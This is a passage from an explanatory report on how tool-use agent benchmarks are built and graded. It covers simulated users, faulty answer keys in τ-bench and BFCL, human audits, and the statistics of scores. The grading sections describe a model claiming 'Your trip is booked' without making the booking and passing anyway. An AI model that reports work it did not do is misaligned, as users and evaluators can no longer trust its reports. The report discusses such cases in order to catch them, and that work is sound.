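Such errors matter more as the tested models improve. When GPT-4o failed about 40% of τ-bench's retail tasks, a simulator that spoiled 12% of conversations caused a minority of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 fails only about 20% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, so if the 12% still applied, the simulator could cause more than half of those failures. The rate varies, since GLM-5.2 could not have reached 98.2% in Japanese telecom if 6% of the conversations had been impossible. Every benchmark builder therefore has to measure it for their own simulator.

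### When part of the user's answer is lost

One way to make a simulated user less tidy is to remove part of what it writes. In *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues split each user reply into sentences and gave each sentence a fixed probability of being replaced by the word "inaudible" in brackets. The simulator's history still contained the full reply. This is more like a bad phone line than a user who leaves something out, because the user has said everything and the marker shows the tested model where something is missing.

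Bao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They trained some versions with complete replies and others with masked ones, and tested them on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B.

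| Replies during training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking lowered every score, and ordinary training with masked replies didn't reliably help. The τ²-bench part used only 34 tasks, so its small differences mean little, but the ToolWOZ results show the same pattern.

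Asking more questions didn't help much. A prompt that warned of incomplete replies made the models ask five times as often after a masked turn, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues also revisited 150 cases where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points, and one request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that remained after a check of the labels. They conclude that the models did not identify which requirement of the task was still open.

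The paper's own training method has the model write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap, then compares attempts that reached the same situation. With 40% of sentences masked, this raised the larger model's ToolWOZ score to 81.5%, from 74.8% with ordinary training.

Masking is an easy way for a benchmark to vary the user without changing the user's goal, and the tester knows exactly what information the model was missing. It doesn't replace clarification tasks, because users who never mention a date leave no marker to show that it's missing. Bao and colleagues say that these silent omissions still need testing.

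### Which method suits which case

Inserting a scripted history is fairer when the next user message should be the same whatever the model does, because every model then gets the same test. If the message should depend on what the model does, the benchmark builder needs a simulated user or at least a set of stored answers.

| Case | Best method |
|---|---|
| Transitions, references to earlier turns, chat | Inserted history |
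| A request that the user changes or withdraws after correct work | Inserted history |
| One missing detail | Stored answers, one for each detail the model might ask about |
| Several missing details, or vague questions from the model | Simulated user |
| Recovery from the model's own mistakes | Simulated user and a check of the final data |
| Actions that only the user can take | Simulated user with its own tools |
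| Claims about success with real customers | People, on a sample of the tasks |

The table omits fixed scripts because, for each job, one of the other methods is better. Fixed scripts are still useful for a quick check that the software works.

The sample for the last row can be small. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking of the tested models stays the same.

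### Removing failures caused by the simulator

A builder can identify the simulator's errors afterwards only if the log contains enough detail. For each conversation, it should store:

- the simulator's model, version, settings and full instructions;
- every message as the simulator wrote it and as the tested model received it;
- all tool calls by either side, with the state of the data after each one;
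- who ended the conversation, and which requests were still open.

Software can flag many problems in this log, such as a date that contradicts the instructions, a detail given before the model asked for it, or a conversation the user ended too early. Two people should then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model they are judging or whether it passed.

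Excluding failures caused by the user or the test software can change scores substantially. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an October 2026 comparison on τ²-bench, the tested model succeeded 61% of the time with people, and 75% after those failures were excluded. With GPT-5.4 Mini as an ordinary simulated user, the figures were 70% and 81%. One simulator designed to be more realistic gave only 50% to 56% before the correction and 74% to 75% after it, almost exactly the human result, so its raw score would have made the model look much worse than it was.

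Removing only the failures that the simulator caused can inflate the score, because simulator errors can also help a model pass. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 conversations, and the simulator caused 12 of the 30 failures. Without those 12, the score is 70 out of 88, or 80%. If, in ten of the passes, the simulator gave away a detail that the model should have asked for, those must be removed too, and the score is 60 out of 78, or 77%. Rerunning all 22 conversations with the same tasks is better still, because every model then keeps the same set. The builder should publish the scores before and after the correction.

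Some user errors should still count against the model. In one τ-bench conversation, the model recommends a lamp, and the simulated customer accepts it without checking whether it has the right features. The model made the bad recommendation, and real customers also accept recommendations without checking them.

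## Checking the answer key and the grader

Suppose a user asks for a trip on Friday, the model correctly books it, and the grader fails the model because the reference answer has the wrong date. A benchmark can contain all the right cases and still mismeasure models because of such faults. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found them in several widely used benchmarks.

### Three ways of grading

*Call matching* compares the model's calls with reference calls. Software first parses each call into a function name and a set of arguments, so spacing and argument order don't matter. It then compares each part with the values the answer key accepts. BFCL grades its single-turn calls this way, and WildToolBench matches each call against its list of valid paths.

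*State checking* runs the model's calls in a simulated system and compares the resulting data with the expected data. τ-bench does this at the end of a conversation. BFCL's multi-turn tasks add a check that the results of the model's calls include those of the reference calls.

In *model grading*, a language model reads the transcript or the final answer and judges it against written criteria.

| Method | Example of a wrong failure | Example of a wrong pass |
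|---|---|---|
| Call matching | The call has "Shanghai, China" and the key accepts only "Shanghai" | The weather call is right, but the reply gives the user the wrong temperature |
| State checking | The booking is right, but its record contains a harmless extra note | The model does nothing, and the expected data is also unchanged |
| Model grading | The answer lacks a detail that the user never asked for | The model writes "Your trip is booked" without having called `book_trip` |

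Call matching and state checking each give the same transcript the same mark every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits τ-bench's database check with "unambiguous success criteria". The comparison is unambiguous, but a person decided what the expected database should contain and may have been wrong.

### Wrong answers in τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) re-audited τ-bench's retail and airline tasks for Amazon. In one retail task, the reference answer exchanges an item for an identical one, although the shop's rules require a different version of the product. In an airline task, the reference answer sends a $150 certificate to a passenger whose flight was delayed. The rules allow this only after the passenger changes or cancels the reservation, and this passenger wanted to do neither. A model that followed the rules would fail both tasks.

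Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems. The main results on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* use only the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks have the wrong passenger details in the answer key, some have a reference answer that cancels a flight that can't be cancelled under the rules, and some ask for actions on past dates.

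In March 2026 Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and other users. But in October, *J-tau* reported that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks it started from were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which one to use, so the model has to guess which card is in the answer key.

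Faulty tasks can hide real differences between models. On six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 attempts and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b passed 6. On the repaired Japanese versions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 and gpt-oss-20b passed 2. The change of language may explain part of the smaller model's lower score, but it can't explain why the larger model improved so much.

The software around the grader can distort scores even more. When a model gave an empty reply or a malformed call, τ-bench's software tried again up to three times, then left the attempt out of the average if the problem persisted. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often gave empty replies, scored 93.3% on airline tasks, the highest of the 11 models compared. When *J-tau* counted those attempts as failures, the model scored 28.7% and came last.

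### The audit of BFCL's conversations

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EigenData*, audited the 200 base conversations in BFCL version 3. They used a system of language-model agents to compare the function descriptions with the code behind them, test the code, and check the reference answers. In March 2026 they reported faults in 143 of the 200 conversations (71.5%):

| Where the fault lies | Conversations affected |
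|---|---|
| Function descriptions | 39 |
| Function code | 91 |
| Reference answers or grading | 82 |

The three counts add up to 212, so at least 35 conversations have more than one kind of fault.

One faulty description is in a support-desk task, where a user asks the model to cancel a ticket that is no longer needed. The description of `close_ticket` defines the ticket number as an integer, but the system stores it as the text `ticket_001`, and the reference answer passes that text. The code looks for an exact match, so no integer can find the ticket. A model can pass only by sending text instead of an integer, which is impossible in an interface that forces calls to match the description.

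In a simulated car, the function `setHeadlights` accepts "on", "off" and "auto", but the code tests only for "on" and treats everything else as "off". A model that chooses "auto" as it gets dark therefore turns the headlights off. The code is clearly wrong, but its effect on this task is debatable. The user asks the model to "flip on the headlights", so an expert might have failed a model that chose "auto" even if the code had worked.

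Some reference answers are wrong. In one task, the model has to sort a file and post the result. The sort tool reorders lines and the file has only one, so the text should not change, but the reference answer posts it with its phrases rearranged. In other tasks, the grader rejects valid alternatives. In one, a user wants a document moved into a folder and renamed, and the grader fails a model that renames it first, although the document ends up in the same folder with the same name.

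The auditors made at least one mistake. In one task, the user wants the storage used by a folder written to a file as a number followed by "bytes". The reference answer calls the tool in a mode that returns "205.00 B", then writes "205 bytes". Chen and colleagues say that no solution can pass both of BFCL's checks, but the reference answer does, and so would any model that made the same two calls. The grader's fault is that it rejects the simpler solution of using the tool's ordinary mode, which returns "205 bytes" directly. Because language-model agents found the faults, anyone planning to use the repaired data should have people confirm a sample.

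The 71.5% is also not the share of marks that were wrong, because a fault doesn't always change the mark. In 28 conversations, for example, the messaging function fails to record who sent a message. The reference calls run on the same code, so a model that makes the right calls will normally produce the same incomplete record and pass. Other faults affect the mark only if a model approaches the task in an unusual way.

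### Do the repaired scores agree with people?

Chen and colleagues repaired the 200 conversations and tested five models from late 2025. To pass, a model had to satisfy three checks: one on its calls, one on whether it used the key functions, and one by a language model that judged the whole attempt. For the human comparison, annotators wrote separate tasks with a language model's help and judged about 40 attempts per model without a reference answer.

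| Model | Original BFCL multi-turn score | Repaired tasks, all three checks | Passed by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 42.5% | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 38.0% | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 32.5% | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.0% | 32.5% | 23 of 42 (55%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.9% | 22.5% | 10 of 43 (23%) |

The repaired scores ranked the models as the annotators did, apart from a tie between GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6. A random order would match the annotators' ranking this closely only one time in 60. On the original leaderboard, GLM-4.6 came first and GPT-5.2 last.

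The scores themselves agree much less closely. Gemini 3 Pro's two results differ by 38 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by less than one point. The tasks were different, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the repaired grader is still too strict or the annotators' tasks were easier for the stronger models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the repairs removed biases from the original ranking. However, the original scores seem to come from all 800 multi-turn tasks, not just the 200 base conversations. One of them is 63.12%, which matches 505 out of 800 but isn't possible on 200 tasks, where every score is a multiple of 0.5%. The scoring rule also changed. Isolating the effect of the repairs would require using both the old and new answer keys to grade attempts at the same 200 tasks.

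The auditors also have a commercial interest, because their company, Eigen AI, sells the data platform they used. Readers can check the individual faults against BFCL's public code, but the claim that the platform produces better rankings needs an independent test.

### How often graders and experts disagree

Another way to audit a benchmark is to check the marks it gave. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published in mid-2026, three experts read the full transcripts of 496 attempts from four benchmark families and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. They disagreed with the official mark in 92 cases (18.5%). The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

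| Benchmark | Grading | Attempts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | State checking, plus checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model grading of the answer's claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL version 4 | Call matching and state checking | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model grading | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test models with large collections of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. Both rely on a model grader. LiveMCPBench had the highest rate of disagreement, but MCP-Atlas had a lower rate than BFCL. The grading method alone evidently doesn't make a benchmark reliable.

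The rates apply to the models the auditors used, which were Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the rest. Another model might trigger other faults. The margins of error are 5 to 9 points, so the difference between τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas could be due to chance.

BFCL's 20% is much lower than the 71.5% in the earlier audit because it is the share of one model's marks that experts would change, whereas the 71.5% is the share of conversations that contain a fault. In 50 conversations that the auditors examined closely, BFCL's software recorded 20 of the 25 failures as differences in the stored data. Some of these were real failures, such as a missing action, but others came from punctuation or from data unrelated to the request.

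For τ²-bench, the auditors also report the direction of the errors. Eight of the 11 were tasks wrongly marked as failed, and three were tasks wrongly marked as passed. Correcting them would raise the score by a net 5 tasks in 112, or about 4.5 percentage points. Readers can't tell from a disagreement rate alone whether a score is too high or too low.

One wrong failure involves a passenger who wants to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The other two reservations cost $402 and $306, and the model correctly answers $708. The answer key requires the text "1628", a total that includes flights the passenger is cancelling. (The auditors list this case under retail, although it plainly comes from the airline tasks.)

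In one example of a wrong pass, a customer asks to return two orders, and the model transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The model passes because the final database matches the expected one, which must also have been unchanged. Checking the database is therefore not enough on its own for any task where the right response doesn't change the data, including most chat tasks, refusals and requests for information.

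### Repeated runs of one benchmark

The auditors ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup. The score ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A single run could therefore be misleading, since the lowest score was 11.5 points below the average and the highest was 7.4 points above it.

Part of this variation comes from the grader. For each attempt, a language model first writes a new list of criteria from the task description, so the criteria can be stricter in one run than in the next, even for the same behaviour. A second request to a language model then produces the verdict. The default grader is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the one LiveMCPBench's builders recommend.

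The 18.9-point range reflects variation in the tested model's behaviour as well as in the grader. If the model had the same 69.4% chance of passing every task, and the tasks didn't affect each other, chance would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Scores on real benchmarks usually vary less, because a model almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others. The standard deviation of 5.4 points in these runs is therefore surprisingly high. Perhaps something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a temporarily unavailable tool server.

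A tester can measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the grader by saving the transcripts from one run and grading them repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with criteria rewritten each time. Any variation with fixed criteria comes from the grader's verdicts, and any additional variation in the second stage comes from rewriting the criteria.

### The auditors' proposed corrections

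*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* proposes replacing the single mark with three: whether the model called the tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether a check of the outcome confirms this. Barres and colleagues had already separated τ²-bench's checks into the final data, required actions, information given to the user, and other statements about the conversation. Separate checks make it easier to find the cause of a failure. In the $708 case, the data and all five expected actions were right, so a reader can see that one piece of text caused the failure.

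The auditors also built a benchmark of their own, Tool-Veritas. Ordinary software first checks the facts, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the right event. All the required checks must pass:

*C* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₘ

where each *g* is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails. A language model judges only what software can't check reliably, such as whether the model explained a booking clearly, and it can't overrule a failed check. With this rule, "Your trip is booked" earns nothing if there is no booking.

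The Tool-Veritas grader agreed with experts on 401 of 420 attempts (95.5%), and in all 19 errors it failed an attempt that the experts had passed. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the experts passed 365 of the 420 attempts, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The tasks also differ from those in the audited benchmarks, and the same group designed the grader and reported its results.

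The remaining errors didn't affect all models equally. The grader made no errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70 attempts but wrongly failed six of GPT-4o mini's. This adds almost nine points to the gap between the two models, even though overall agreement is high.

### WildToolBench's own checks

Yu and colleagues used software to check all the reference calls in WildToolBench's answer key for invented functions, invented parameters, wrong types and unnecessary calls. Five experts then read every conversation in full, corrected the mistakes, and marked which calls depended on others. Nine people worked on the data for a month.

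In each of several review rounds that followed, annotators checked a random 20% of the data, marked possible errors and resolved them together. Different pairs of experts then checked a different sample. The share of data without detected problems rose from 62% to 78%, 86%, 94% and finally 100%, by which point every item had been reviewed at least once.

The starting figure was low mainly because the dialogue was unnatural, so it doesn't mean that 38% of the reference calls were wrong. The annotators then rewrote the dialogue, but rewriting can create errors too, because a shorter message may leave out something the model needs.

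The final 100% means that the reviewers found no more problems. Five samples of 20% are just enough to cover the data once, so most items probably had only one review of this kind. The reviewers also settled disagreements by discussion, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often people agreed when they judged the same items independently.

Careful in-house checking has missed many errors in other benchmarks. BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, used two annotators who couldn't see each other's work, followed by an expert review. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found widespread errors in it. Errors also remained in τ-bench, even though its builders had refined every task before release.

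No outside group seems to have published a re-annotation of WildToolBench. Yu and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR, but peer reviewers rarely check a thousand reference answers. The stated 100% should therefore count as the builders' own assessment. One reason to recheck it is that the published pseudocode discards some valid paths.

An outside check would be fairly easy because Yu and colleagues have released the data, code and transcripts. A reviewer could start with tasks that every model failed, then look at those where several strong models made the same supposedly wrong call. Experience with Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line work, supports this order. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The faulty tasks included some that no model had solved, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that none remained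 unsolved after the repairs.

Those repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. Repairs may have reversed a ranking in BFCL, but they don't always do that, and the only way to find out is to regrade.

### A procedure for checking a benchmark

A builder can find most of these faults before publishing any scores. The steps below go from the cheapest to the most expensive.

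1. Run every reference answer on the real tools, and check each call against its function description. The run catches calls that crash, and the second check catches faults like the ticket number. The builders of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) replayed their reference answers and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, which led them to correct 101.

2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the answer key to solve the tasks. A reference answer always matches itself, so the first step can't reveal that a sorted text is wrong. If the person's solution differs from the reference, either the key is wrong or the task has a second valid answer. Tasks that every model fails should come first. One model's solutions aren't enough, because, as *J-tau*'s builders say of their own check with GLM-5.2, they may reflect that model's biases.

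3. Give the grader other answers whose correct marks are known. For a Friday booking, it should pass a model that looks up the weather first or writes the city as "Shanghai, China". It should fail a model that does nothing, books Thursday, books Friday twice, or claims to have booked without making a call.

4. Have experts review a random sample of real attempts, including both passes and failures. If they read only failures, they will find only the errors that lower scores. They shouldn't know which model they are judging or what mark it received. For *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), a reviewer worked this way on 100 cases and found one wrong pass and two wrong failures.

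5. If a language model does the grading, fix its criteria and version, and grade the same transcripts several times.

6. Publish the disagreement rate for each task type, with wrong passes and wrong failures shown separately.

The last step requires some arithmetic, because the sample usually contains a different mix of passes and failures from the full results. Suppose a model passes 80 of 256 clarification tasks and fails 176. Experts review 40 of each and find two wrong passes (5%) and six wrong failures (15%). The estimates for the full set are then

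wrong passes: 0.05 × 80 = 4

wrong failures: 0.15 × 176 ≈ 26

The disagreement rate is 30 out of 256, or about 12%, and the corrected score is (80 − 4 + 26) / 256, or about 40% instead of 31%. The correction is imprecise because six wrongly marked failures in a sample of 40 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 29%. A builder who wants to correct scores, and not just detect a problem, needs a larger sample.

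Agreement rates are hard to compare when almost all attempts pass or almost all fail. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts gave passes and failures at their usual rates but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Tool-Veritas, *p*ₒ is 0.955 and *p*ₑ is 0.739, so kappa is 0.83.

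*ToolRobustBench* (2026) shows why separate agreement figures are useful. It compared its grader with trained annotators on 140 records. The two agreed in 89.5% of cases on whether the task had succeeded (κ = 0.78), but in only 81.4% on the main cause of an error (κ = 0.76). The benchmark's success rates therefore deserve somewhat more trust than its explanations of failure.

Clarification tasks need the largest samples, because judging whether a question was useful takes more interpretation than comparing two dates. The sample should also include several models of different strength, so that the builder can notice if the grader is unfair to one of them. When the builder corrects the key, they should give the benchmark a new version number and regrade every model's saved transcripts. If the correction changes the task or the tools, the models have to attempt that task again.

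## Turning results into scores and comparing models

How a benchmark combines marks affects how good a model looks and which model ranks first, even when every mark is right. Yu and colleagues write in the summary of the WildToolBench paper that no model exceeds 15% accuracy. They mean session accuracy, though they don't specify this there. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 14.45% of the sessions but 61.04% of the tasks.

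### How task errors multiply

A session counts only if all four of its tasks are right. If success on one task had no connection with success on the others, session accuracy would be the product of the accuracies at the four positions:

*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Multiplying the four task scores for Gemini 2.0 Thinking gives 0.7813 × 0.6367 × 0.5195 × 0.5039 = 13.0%, a little below the observed 14.45%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 5.5%, compared with an observed 5.86%. The low session scores therefore come mostly from ordinary errors compounding over four tasks, so there is no need to assume that models also fail in some special way over a whole conversation.

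The product fits some models less well:

| Model | Sessions predicted by the product, of 256 | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 33 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 32 |
| o1 | 30 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 15 |

All six models completed more sessions than predicted, probably because some sessions are easier than others. Suppose a model gets 80% of tasks right in half of the sessions and 40% in the other half. Its overall task accuracy is 60%, so its predicted completion rate for four-task sessions is 0.6⁴, or 13%. But it completes 41% of the easy sessions and 3% of the hard ones, or 22% overall. The mix of task types can't produce this effect if each of the 256 sequences occurs once, because each type in one position then appears equally often with every type in the others. Clear tool descriptions or a familiar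 subject could make a whole session easier, because all four tasks share them.

The same multiplication gives the per-task accuracy a model needs before users can rely on it for a whole conversation. To complete 90% of four-task sessions, it must get about 97.4% of tasks right, if errors are independent and accuracy is the same at each position.

| Accuracy per task | Two-task sessions | Four-task sessions | Ten-task sessions |
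|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 97.4% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Session accuracies are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different session lengths. Lengthening sessions from four tasks to ten will make scores fall sharply, even if the new tasks are no harder.

Session accuracy is still worth reporting because task accuracy doesn't show how failures are spread across sessions. Of two models with 75% task accuracy, one might fail one task in every session, for a session accuracy of zero. The other might fail every task in a quarter of the sessions and complete the rest, leaving three users in four fully satisfied. Readers need both figures and the number of tasks per session to tell these models apart.

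### Sampling error

Gemini 2.0 Thinking's 14.45% is 37 sessions out of 256. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1445 × 0.8555 / 256) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 points. On a new set of similar sessions, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 19%. The statement that no model exceeds 15% is true of these 256 sessions, but it isn't a reliable limit on what the models can do.

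The margin also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 32, o1 and GLM-4.5 completed 31 each, and GPT-4o completed 30. The top six of 57 models are within seven sessions of each other. When scores are this close, part of the top model's lead is probably luck. GPT-5, with 15 sessions, is clearly behind the leader, because the gap is 8.6 points and the margin is about 5.

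Task accuracy is more precise because there are 1,024 tasks. The simple formula gives Gemini 2.0 Thinking a margin of 3 points. That is slightly too small if the tasks in a session tend to succeed or fail together, as the table of predicted sessions suggests they do. It is safer to score each session from 0 to 4 and calculate the margin from the spread of those 256 scores.

Yu and colleagues' results tables give one figure per model, without margins of error. A leaderboard can easily include these margins. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which covers coding tests, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 40.0% in November 2026, with a range from 24.0% to 56.0%. The range is wide because the test has only 30 tasks. Readers can see from it that a model scoring 45% isn't necessarily better.

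### Comparing two models on the same sessions

When two models have attempted the same sessions, calculating a separate margin of error for each makes poor use of the data. Sessions that both completed or both failed don't show which model is better, so a *paired comparison* uses only the sessions that one model completed and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, each of these sessions is equally likely to have been completed by either model.

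Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed five more sessions than Claude Sonnet 4. How much those five mean depends on the overlap, which the published totals don't give. Here are three possibilities:

| Completed by both | Only by Gemini | Only by Claude | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 46% |
| 28 | 9 | 4 | 27% |
| 32 | 5 | 0 | 6% |

The last row is the most favourable case for Gemini, because it assumes that Gemini completed all 32 sessions that Claude did. Even then, two equally good models would split the five sessions that only one of them completed five to nil, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. Gemini's lead over Claude is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, however many sessions both models completed. Its six-session lead over o1 would be significant only if Gemini had completed every session that o1 did.

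Pairing works better with task scores because they give more cases to compare. For most pairs of models, a paired comparison needs the results for each task, so a builder should publish those along with the totals. The released WildToolBench transcripts already allow these comparisons.

### Repeated runs

Chance affects a score in two ways. The builder might have written different tasks, and the model might have answered the same tasks differently. Repeating the run reduces only the second kind of variation, which can be large. On LiveMCPBench, the score for one setup varied by almost 19 points over 23 runs, although the benchmark's grader contributed to the variation.

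In an invented example, a model has an 80% chance of passing half of a benchmark's 256 tasks and a 20% chance of passing the other half, so its average is 50%. One run gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 4.4 points, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.7, because another set of 256 tasks might contain more easy ones. A builder who wants a smaller margin needs more tasks.

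Averaging also hides something users care about, which is whether the model will succeed again on a request it has handled before. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^*k* (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the probability that a model succeeds in every one of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If the tester has run a task *n* times and the model passed *c* times, the estimate for that task is

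C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

A task's pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which the model passed every run. A model that passed a task in four runs out of five has a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%, on that task. The benchmark's score is the average pass^*k* over all tasks.

Suppose two models each average 70% on ten tasks. One always passes the same seven and always fails the other three, so its pass^3 is 70%. The other has a 70% chance of passing each task, so its pass^3 is 0.7³, or about 34%. A developer could deploy the first model for the seven tasks it can do and send the rest to a person, but couldn't divide the tasks this way with the second model because any request might fail.

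CAR-bench, which ran a competition for agents in 2026, uses this rule with three runs. A task scores 1 only if the agent solves it in all three, and the leaderboard also shows the single-run rate. Showing both is sensible because pass^*k* falls as *k* rises, and a low value can come from either poor or erratic performance.

A faulty simulated user also makes a model look erratic. In the review of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulator spoiled 6% of conversations. If it did so at random, a perfect model would have a pass^3 of 0.94³, or 83%. The tester should therefore remove or rerun spoiled conversations before calculating pass^3.

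Pass^*k* and session accuracy both require a series of successes, but session accuracy drops when a conversation contains several different tasks, while pass^*k* drops when a model handles one task inconsistently. A builder can combine them by running each four-task session three times and counting the sessions in which every task succeeds every time.

### Weights can change the ranking

On WildToolBench's overall task accuracy, which weights the four task types equally, Gemini 2.0 Thinking leads xLAM-2-70B by 61.0% to 48.7%. Now suppose a service's requests are 60% single calls, 20% several calls, 10% clarification and 10% chat:

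| Task type | Share of requests | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | xLAM-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 60% | 56.64% | 64.45% |
| Several calls | 20% | 40.23% | 36.72% |
| Clarification | 10% | 52.34% | 28.91% |
| Chat | 10% | 94.92% | 64.84% |
| Weighted accuracy | | 56.8% | 55.4% |

The lead shrinks from 12 points to 1.4. If single calls made up more than about 66% of requests and the other three types kept their relative proportions, xLAM-2-70B would come first. The models' answers are the same in every case. BFCL's overall score also depends on the weights its builders chose for each part.

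Uneven weights also make a score less precise. The margin of error on Gemini's score grows from about 3 points with equal weights to about 4 with these, because the result depends mainly on the 256 single-call tasks. The margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 5 points, so this test can't be used to tell which is better for this service.

Weighting by frequency treats every failure as equally serious, so a needless weather lookup after "thanks" counts as much as a trip booked for the wrong day. If a failed clarification does five times as much harm as any other failure, multiplying its weight by five and rescaling the weights to total 100% gives Gemini 55.5% and xLAM 47.8%, which brings the lead back to almost 8 points. The factor of five is a judgement that a benchmark builder can't make for every service. The best they can do is publish the accuracy and number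 of tasks for each task type, and let developers apply their own weights.

### Are older benchmarks saturated?

Yu and colleagues use their scores to argue that the apparent progress in tool use is spurious, because earlier benchmarks overlook how users behave. They add that these benchmarks tend to be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The most striking evidence is that GPT-5 scores 96.7% on τ²-bench telecom but 5.9% on WildToolBench.

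Their own comparison doesn't support the first claim for the models they tested. Of the ten models, GPT-5 has the highest telecom score at 97%, followed by Kimi K2 at 65.8%, while GPT-4o and GLM-4.5 score about 25%, so the test separates these models very well. On the original τ-bench, the ten models score between 52% and 72%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Yu and colleagues collected the figures from developers' reports, the BFCL leaderboard and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the testing conditions may differ. They label the chart "session accuracy", but it includes BFCL version 2, which has only single-turn requests rather than sessions. The row for Claude Opus 4 has a WildToolBench score of 9.4%, but the full results list that score under Claude Opus 4.1.

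By 2026, however, telecom was saturated. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 scored 98.0% in April, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and no tuning of the instructions. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, which publishes independent results, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 first with 99.1% each, then GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. On 114 tasks, 99.1% is equivalent to a single failure. Two of the top three are "Flash" models, a label developers usually give to lighter and cheaper versions, so a top score no longer identifies the strongest model.

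In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test in its overall index with a banking test from τ³-bench, which it expected to separate leading models better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in a later version of the index, none of them from the τ-bench family.

Progress on a benchmark can be real even if the benchmark is now saturated. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on telecom in 2025, and a year later several models solved nearly every task. These newer models were much better at guiding a simulated customer through repairs to a phone. Results from one narrow domain can't show whether that skill carries over to other conversations.

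### Why GPT-5's two scores differ

Part of the gap comes from the measures, since only the 5.9% session accuracy requires four successes in a row. One telecom problem can take many actions, so the benchmarks are hard to compare directly, but a rough adjustment is possible. GPT-5 solved 49.1% of WildToolBench's individual tasks, compared with 96.7% of telecom problems. If a session consisted of four telecom problems, each with a 96.7% chance of success, session accuracy would be about 87%, compared with 5.9% on WildToolBench. The gap is large in both comparisons, so the choice of measure leaves much of it unexplained.

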